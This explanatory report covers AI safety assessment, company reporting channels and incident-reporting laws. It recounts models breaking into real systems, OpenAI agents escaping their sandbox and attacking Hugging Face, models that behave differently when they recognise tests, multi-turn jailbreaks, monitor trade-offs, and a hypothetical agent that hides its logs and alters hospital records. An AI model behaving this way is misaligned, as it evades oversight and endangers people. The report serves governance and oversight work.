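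McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the acceleration, along with new safety and security measures. Five days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing suggests the study may have hurried that decision, but Anthropic was already comparing its progress with the threshold and could have made the decision anyway.

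In a clearer case, preparing to share records with an assessor led a company to discover an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

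### Four days with Astra

Most assessors have far less time than METR had at Anthropic. Before OpenAI released Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

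When testers find no successful attacks, the result is weaker evidence of safety if they had less time. If the biologists testing Heron's filter had four days instead of 20, they could make only a fifth as many attempts, and if none succeeded, the highest success rate they could not rule out would be about five times as high. Losing time may do even more harm to tests that depend on new ideas, since testers often need several days to learn how a model behaves before they can think of a good attack.

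Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that turns down a rushed test may not get to test the model at all, and the company can still release it. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

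Even eleven weeks may be too short to answer a broad question. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

### Relying on the developer's data

Assessors who work with a company's data can reach different answers depending on which data they use. METR based its figure of 1.9 on Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, and other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

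Only Anthropic could provide the scores of its unreleased models, so nobody could check them against an independent source, but METR could decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a whole company faster. In May, it had been just as sceptical of a staff survey that Anthropic used to support the opposite conclusion, that its model could do little. This consistency suggests that METR was not looking for reasons to agree or disagree with the company.

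Assessors can do less about records they never see. The fourth incident at Anthropic was in a set of records that the company had overlooked until someone noticed them while preparing material for METR. Otherwise, Anthropic could have handed over incomplete records in good faith, and METR could have miscounted the incidents even with a flawless analysis.

### Models that recognise tests

Many assessments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models have become so good at recognising their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. This is especially hard for outside testers, who often have to invent a company, its files and its employees, because a capable model may notice details that don't fit.

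OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to check obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might ignore a warning if it thinks the test measures skill but obey it if it thinks the test measures obedience. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

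The tests were still useful for comparing models, because models that scored better on them also tended to behave better in real use. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that one model is safer than another while having little idea how often either will misbehave. That is enough to choose between two versions of Heron, but a risk report has to show that the risk is low, which depends on the actual rate of misbehavior.

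Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, published a more pessimistic post on its blog. The post expresses uncertainty about whether today's techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned model in about a year.

### From the test to real use

Test results can also fail to apply in other settings even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that the problem grows when evaluators move from a single model to a whole system or a group of agents, because many more things can affect the result.

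Assessment is difficult partly because short tests are easy to run but real use can involve long conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a research paper Anthropic published on 13 November argued that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model may refuse a dangerous question asked directly but answer it after a user has changed the context over 20 messages.

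METR's study of Anthropic had a related limitation, since it mainly measured progress on well-specified tasks that a computer can mark. If AI has improved less at messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run, research at Anthropic has sped up by less than the benchmarks suggest.

Testing can still be useful despite these objections. Mallen also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing it to pursue a long-term goal. Many weak observations from different settings can together support a conclusion like this. Assessors can't get that variety from a few days with one model before its release, which is another reason to let them study records of ordinary use.

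### A small field with close ties

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, says the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR's eleven-week study took about 27 person-weeks. METR now has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. An organisation that assigned six people to each of the six companies in the White House accord would need 36 people.

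METR funds its work with donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. In its progress report for November 2025, it was still seeking money for all three of its main lines of work: measuring capabilities, assessing risk and studying how well automated monitoring works (METR, 2025).

That free use is valuable, and METR has acknowledged in a report that its access to models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the best-qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed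 paths during their careers. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account, but does not remove them.

Larger firms could add capacity, but they have commercial ties of their own. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, and another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. A firm of Accenture's size could meet the financial conditions Anthropic sets for evaluators and still be reluctant to publish findings that would deter its customers.

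The shortage of assessors also affects which subjects get proper scrutiny. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure in the August risk report was in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic had not run its filters on a large number of contractor chats. But SecureBio, which is reviewing that chapter, has less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

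### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who publicly argued their case the following week, on 8 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside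 safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied doing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). It said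 it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes but could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside assessors. It published no details of the violations, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment. But the two accounts overlap. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In Balesni and Korbak's case, much of the disagreement may therefore be about what they were allowed to share, and whether OpenAI would have treated less critical employees the same way.

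Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November. The two researchers also feared that their former colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to check because frightened employees would be unlikely to say so. Mowshowitz expected the dismissals to discourage open discussion whatever the reason for them, and noted that nobody still at OpenAI had commented.

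Written rules on what employees may tell an assessor would protect staff, who would know the limits, and the company, which could point to the rule that someone had broken. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that six days after the dispute became public, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo may interview makes the limits somewhat clearer, but mainly for the people on it.

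## Setting up reporting channels inside the company

Outside assessors see a company for a few weeks at a time, so its own staff are usually the first to notice that something has gone wrong. Staff need a way to tell someone who can act. A company should have an incident channel for failures of a model or its safeguards, and a separate noncompliance channel for suspected breaches of its safety framework.

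### Why one channel is not enough

Suppose the framework of Heron's developer requires the pathogen filter to run at all times and staff to test it every month.

| Event | Incident? | Noncompliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets past the filter, although staff have done every test | Yes | No |
| Staff skip a monthly test, but the filter keeps working | No | Yes |
| An engineer turns the filter off to speed up the service, and a user gets instructions for a pathogen | Yes | Yes |
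| A company biologist thinks the filter is too weak, although it has passed every test and nobody has beaten it | No | No |

When a user gets past the filter, speed matters most, and the engineers will want to question whoever noticed. An employee who reports the skipped test may be accusing a manager, so the report may need to be anonymous and the investigator shouldn't work for that manager. A single form that goes to the head of the filter team would be useless for reporting the skipped test, although it would work for reporting that a user got past the filter. If an engineer has turned the filter off, both processes should start, so that one person turns it back on within minutes while another finds out why a single engineer was able to turn it off.

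The biologist's doubt fits neither channel, but it may be the most useful of the four reports because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### From detection to correction

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a channel for possible incidents, which the company may learn of from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists several ways for outsiders to report problems, including a form for security flaws, a bug bounty programme and an email address for safety issues.

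A company needs several sources of incident reports because each one misses some incidents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an automated alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its own role in the Hugging Face attack, though the alert came six days after the attack's peak. The Next Web therefore went too far when it argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered their agents' breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection.

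Staff then triage the event, deciding whether it is an incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. OpenAI uses broader definitions than the law does, so staff can start work before anyone decides whether the event is legally reportable. The published outline gives no severity scale. Heron's developer might allow a week to fix an odd answer, but wake staff at night if the model gave out working instructions for making a pathogen.

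Serious incidents then have to reach someone with the power to stop the work. OpenAI doesn't name such a person in its outline, but an alert rule it announced in August partly addresses this. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to prove the alarm false or pause the work.

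The strength of this rule is that uncertainty leads to a pause, so nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous, which could take days. Besides Astra, the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Its weakness is that three teams share the decision, and one of them may be running the work that has to stop. OpenAI has not explained what happens if they disagree. Heron's developer could avoid the problem by letting any one team pause the work and requiring all three to agree before it restarts. It could also have the system stop the work automatically after 30 minutes unless someone has recorded a reason to continue.

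Once the danger is contained, OpenAI's response teams look for the root cause, scope and impact. They can determine these only if they look back far enough. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research but limited their review to roughly the week of the breach, as Fortune (2026) reported. That period excluded the earlier warnings, which could have shown why nobody stopped the tests in time, though OpenAI covered them in its own report.

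Companies should fix the cause of a problem as well as the damage. OpenAI's outline includes longer-term fixes, but staff "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is firmer and includes both reviews after serious incidents and updates to policies and practices.

The company must also decide whether to report the incident to anyone outside. OpenAI checks its legal duties and voluntary commitments, then bases the report on what its investigation has found. Some legal deadlines are as short as 24 hours, so the company often has to decide before the investigation is finished.

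### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's framework includes a channel for reporting noncompliance. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed problem, keep a record and protect the employee from retaliation.

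Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. This lets directors notice patterns, such as four unconfirmed complaints about the same test. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it does not have to tell the public.

The alternative recipient matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models and interprets unclear parts of the policy. An employee who thinks the company released a model without a required analysis may be challenging the officer's own decision. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

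The framework has no matching rule for the chief executive, who approves risk reports together with the officer. A complaint that a risk report was inadequate could therefore go to an executive who works for one of the people who approved it. Sending every complaint about a jointly approved decision to a director would solve this.

Vague terms such as "significantly more capable" are another obstacle for both employees and auditors. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should encourage questions from people who aren't sure enough to make an accusation.

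The channel is also narrow. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) pointed out that an earlier version of the reporting policy covered only suspected breaches of the framework and left other wrongdoing to policies that were not yet public. However, that version seemed open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as employees.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft differ

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". An intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days, investigates credible allegations and normally updates the reporter within 30 days.

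Otherwise, noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework counts as an AI Safety Concern, which leads to a review instead of a formal investigation. The compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can send the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

This works well for the biologist who thinks Heron's filter is too weak, because reasonable people can disagree about that and the aim is to get the argument to the right people. It works much less well for a report of noncompliance, because the right people can break a rule even when they have all the information. An employee who agreed with the Midas Project that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked required safeguards might have reported it and learned only that the right people had made the decision.

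AIWI welcomed the separate safety category and the compliance team's central role, which reduces the potential conflicts of interest when a company's lawyers handle complaints. AIWI could not tell whether the experts who review safety concerns come from inside or outside OpenAI.

Microsoft directs concerns about its framework to its existing channels for reporting misconduct, with an anonymous option and protection from retaliation. In November 2025 it added a "Trusted Technology Review" category to its reporting portal, according to a company memo published by GeekWire. A familiar portal is easy to find, but the framework doesn't state who receives the reports or how quickly they must respond.

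| Channel | Who receives reports | What the reporter hears | What the board hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The responsible officer, another executive or, for complaints about the officer, a director | No timetable in the framework | All reports, every quarter |
| OpenAI, safety concerns | The compliance team | When the review ends | Selected cases |
| Microsoft | Existing channels, with no named recipient | No timetable in the framework | General oversight only |
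| SB 53 minimum | The company chooses | Monthly updates | All covered reports, every quarter |

### What California's law adds

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, but doesn't have to share them with an officer or director accused in a report.

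SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a report that a developer has not followed its framework may now describe a breach of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee with reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law can report it to the authorities and is protected against retaliation. Only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

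If a covered employee sues, they must show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Shifting the burden of proof this way helps employees because the company holds most of the records.

The law has large gaps, however. LawAI notes that it leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing, and outside evaluators. It's also unclear who counts as a covered employee. This part of the law protects a warning only if it concerns a danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A covered employee who warned that a lawful product might kill 40 people would not be protected under it.

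Covered employees can use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest hunch could use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if their identity leaked and the company retaliated.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but only up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. A lawsuit by the employee is therefore a more serious threat to a large developer than that fine.

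### Fear and false alarms

Employees are unlikely to report problems if they expect to be punished for it, even if company policy says they are protected. OpenAI and Anthropic once had contract terms that could stop employees from criticising them after leaving. According to AIWI, both companies dropped these terms from their standard agreements after public criticism in May 2024. Anthropic's framework now bars any such term that would stop someone from publicly raising safety concerns.

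Anonymity protects reporters less in a small team. If only five people know that Heron's monthly test didn't happen, their manager can probably guess who reported it. OpenAI says it cannot trace anonymous reports through their metadata, but the details in a report can still reveal who wrote it.

Staff also need to know whom they may talk to. OpenAI's policy lets them report to government authorities without telling the company first. It does not extend this permission to outside assessors, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, an employee might reasonably hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem.

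An automated monitor can report problems that employees might keep quiet about for fear of punishment, but it can produce more alerts than people can take seriously. Suppose Heron runs a million sessions a month, of which ten are dangerous. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions. Staff then receive about 1,009 alerts a month, fewer than 1% of them real. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes about 500 hours.

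A second, slower check might remove 99% of the false alarms and one of the nine real alarms. Staff would then see about ten false alarms and eight real ones, few enough to investigate properly, but the system would miss two dangerous sessions instead of one. OpenAI's multistage monitoring involves the same trade-off.

An earlier OpenAI system for monitoring coding agents reviewed tens of millions of records over about five months. It raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity, according to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. That was few enough for people to handle. But the figures don't include dangerous sessions the system missed, so the absence of top-level alerts is only weak evidence that nothing serious happened.

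### Warnings that did not stop the work

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

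By 4 July, the agents' activity had caused an outage on an internal software server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team blocked a known way for the agents to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed, and the main attack began on 8 July. OpenAI later said that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

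Detection and the server repair both worked at least partly in this case, but the connection between them failed. One team had seen what the agents were doing, while another treated the result as a security fault. OpenAI's governance framework has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity, which makes sense because they require different skills. But when an AI model causes a security fault, both groups need to examine it, and neither should be able to close the case alone.

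Someone also needed to be responsible for the May observation. Heron's developer could assign every unexplained escape from a test environment to a named person, who could stop the tests until someone had explained the escape. A later team could not then restart the tests without knowing about it.

### From an incident back to the evaluation

The people who run evaluations also need to hear about incidents. OpenAI's governance framework gives them a way to do so for models covered by the EU's rules, because it adopts the Code of Practice's requirement to update a model's report when a serious incident undermines the case that the model is safe.

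That route is weakest for models used only inside the company, which the framework covers only in some cases. Yet an internal-only research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic's framework doesn't require a new analysis after an incident either.

Before closing an incident, Heron's developer should require the head of evaluations to record whether existing tests would have predicted it. If they would not have, the developer should change the tests and rerun them on every model with similar abilities.

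### What remains private

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do not appear to publish how many noncompliance reports they receive, how many they confirm, how long their investigations take or how many people who file reports later complain of retaliation. Anthropic's quarterly updates go to its board, and OpenAI has apparently not disclosed how often the 30-minute rule has led to a pause.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack leaves a similar gap. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the account for including almost none of the reasoning of the models or employees involved. Readers therefore don't know whether anyone on the team that saw the warning signs in May tried to raise the alarm.

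Report counts alone would be hard to interpret, because a year without reports could mean that staff followed every rule or that they were afraid to report violations. Comparing the reports with audit results would be more informative. If auditors found ten breaches that staff must have known about, and staff had reported only one, the channel would be failing.

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, of the reports received from covered employees. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. The summary will not include complaints that staff make only inside their company.

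## Reporting an incident to authorities and other developers

After an incident, a company may fix its own model while other developers' models still have the same weakness and officials don't know that anyone was in danger. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one.

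Suppose a user of Heron, the imaginary biology model, finds wording that gets past its filter. Blocking that wording and closing the user's account is incident response, which contains the damage in real time. If the user has hurt someone, the developer may have to notify a public authority, which is incident reporting. A specific event triggers it, the law usually requires it, and information flows mainly from the company to the authority. Sending the wording to other developers so they can test their own filters is information sharing, which is continuous, runs in every direction, and can start before anyone is harmed.

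The Forum wants to keep the three separate because a system designed for one purpose can work badly for another. An authority that collects reports may have nobody able to act on them, and a company that fears a fine may stop telling its competitors about weaknesses.

### The sharing agreement of March 2025

All the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

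- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data;
- threats, such as details of people trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

Competitors that exchange technical details risk giving away trade secrets or breaking competition law, so the Forum first had to build legal and technical protections. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as designing evaluations, improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. If another member explained how its model had learned to design toxins, Heron's developer could use the explanation to write a test but not to sell a better chemistry assistant.

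The Forum has published little about the agreement's results. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has not published figures for how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many led to a fix. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, called the details of the agreement's use unclear, and the Forum's 2026 statements have clarified them only slightly.

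The agreement also covers only the Forum's members. The institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other companies, and no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies and is exploring arrangements with governments.

### What the law requires

In the same review, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Legal duties have since made such a process necessary.

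The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (European Commission draft guidance, 2025; Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). Providers of high-risk AI systems and providers of the most capable general-purpose models report under separate articles of the Act.

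For the general-purpose models, the Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 details how companies should report incidents. A company's initial report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company can give the root cause in a later report. Signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and make it easier for users and other companies to report them. The Code is voluntary, but companies must report incidents even if they don't follow it.

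California uses a narrower definition. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

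As in the law's whistleblower rules, the threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York has adopted the same four categories. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the amended text sets a much shorter deadline (New York State Senate, 2026).

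| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
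| Clock starts | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | When it discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline in the Code | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
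| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amended report | Optional amended report |
| Confidentiality | The Act protects confidential information | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

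California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The two states require frontier developers of any size to report incidents, but their fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fines are modest for companies of that size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for one unreported incident in California.

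Confidentiality mainly protects a report from the public, and neither state's law bars the government from using a report against the company that filed it. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, the official who can sue for the fines. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but leaves open whether this will hold in practice.

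### Where the definitions diverge

If a thief copied Heron's weights and nobody was harmed, the Code would call for a report within five days, because it counts theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. This is arguable, since the Code gives precedence to the Act's own definition, which doesn't mention cybersecurity. In California and New York, the theft would become reportable only if it led to a death or an injury, by which time the thief might have been using the copy for months. The part of SB 53 that protects employees, however, has a wider definition that also covers a theft that damages only property.

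The difference is just as large for small-scale misuse. Suppose a user persuades Heron to explain how to poison a relative, and the relative becomes seriously ill. The EU's rules call for a report because of the harm to health. The state laws probably don't, since nobody gained unauthorized access to the weights, the developer did not lose control in the usual sense, and the harm is far below the catastrophic level.

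Events inside a test are harder to classify. After the Hugging Face attack, which began in a hacking test, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only injuries, deaths and catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of test. The statute is slightly broader. Its deception category requires no injury and excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, which a hacking test may not be. But OpenAI could still have argued that its models had not used deception, or had not shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

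The other three categories have no exclusion for tests. If a model escaped from a test and injured someone, the developer would have to report the incident in both states. The Code has no exclusion for tests either, but a failure that stays inside the test environment would rarely cause the kind of harm the Code covers.

In voluntary federal guidance from October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator put in place. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The definition excludes any attack in which a person directs the agent, however much harm the attack does. The guidance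 therefore covers many failures that the state laws miss, but not the poisoning.

### One incident under three sets of rules

A hypothetical incident shows how the deadlines interact. It is March 2027, and Heron is on sale in the EU, California and New York. A Heron agent is doing routine software work for a customer when a monitor raises an alert. The company's staff don't yet know whether the cause is a bug, an attack or a model acting on its own.

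| Time | What the developer knows | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 (hour 0) | The agent contacted a server it had no permission to use; staff pause it | Nothing due | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| Monday, 17:00 (hour 8) | It entered a hospital's laboratory system with a stolen password, perhaps on an attacker's orders | Five-day clock starts | Nothing due | Nothing due |
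| Tuesday, 15:00 (hour 30) | There was no attacker, and the agent deleted records of its own commands | Clock running | Possibly a deception incident | Possibly a deception incident |
| Wednesday, 11:00 (hour 50) | The agent apparently altered blood results; a patient got the wrong dose and is in intensive care, and others may be at risk | 15-day limit for harm to health also applies | 24-hour and 15-day clocks start | 24-hour and 72-hour clocks start |
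| Thursday, 11:00 (hour 74) | Staff are still tracing the changes | | Urgent warning due | Urgent warning due |
| Saturday, 11:00 (hour 122) | The agent's changes caused the injury | | | Report due |
| Saturday, 17:00 (hour 128) | No new information | Initial report due | | |
| Thursday 18 March | The investigation continues | | Report due | |

On Monday evening, the developer doesn't know who was directing the agent. The EU deadline depends on the model's involvement in a serious breach, regardless of who was directing it. A reasonable suspicion is enough, so the developer can't wait until it has ruled out an attacker.

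The hardest decision comes on Tuesday. Deleting the records looks like deception, but it may not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. In California, the developer could plausibly keep investigating before concluding that it had discovered a reportable incident. In New York, the reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If it already had those facts on Tuesday, its report is due at 15:00 on Friday, 20 hours earlier than the table shows, and a cautious developer would file by then.

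The hospital's call on Wednesday removes most of the doubt. The urgent warning is probably the most valuable report, because a public health agency could ask whether the agent had entered other hospitals' systems. California's 15-day deadline still leaves room for argument. If the developer confirmed only on Friday that the agent's changes had caused the injury, it might count from that day and report on 20 March. New York's wording makes that later start much harder to justify.

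In the EU, the reporting deadline can also move closer if an incident becomes more serious. If the hospital announced on Wednesday that it had permanently lost the laboratory system, the two-day limit for critical infrastructure might apply. That limit would run from Monday evening, when the developer learned of its model's involvement, so the report would be due at 17:00 on Wednesday, six hours after the call. The developer could argue that the disruption was a new incident, or that the Code's allowance for exceptional circumstances applied. Reporting the breach early would avoid the problem.

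The rules also lead to very different records of an incident. After an initial report on Saturday 6 March, the EU's AI Office should receive an update by 3 April. If the company resolved the incident on 30 April, its final report, including the root cause, would be due by 29 June. In the two states, the official record could be a short statement written before anyone understood the cause. New York's office has the power to require more information after an incident and could fix this weakness with a regulation.

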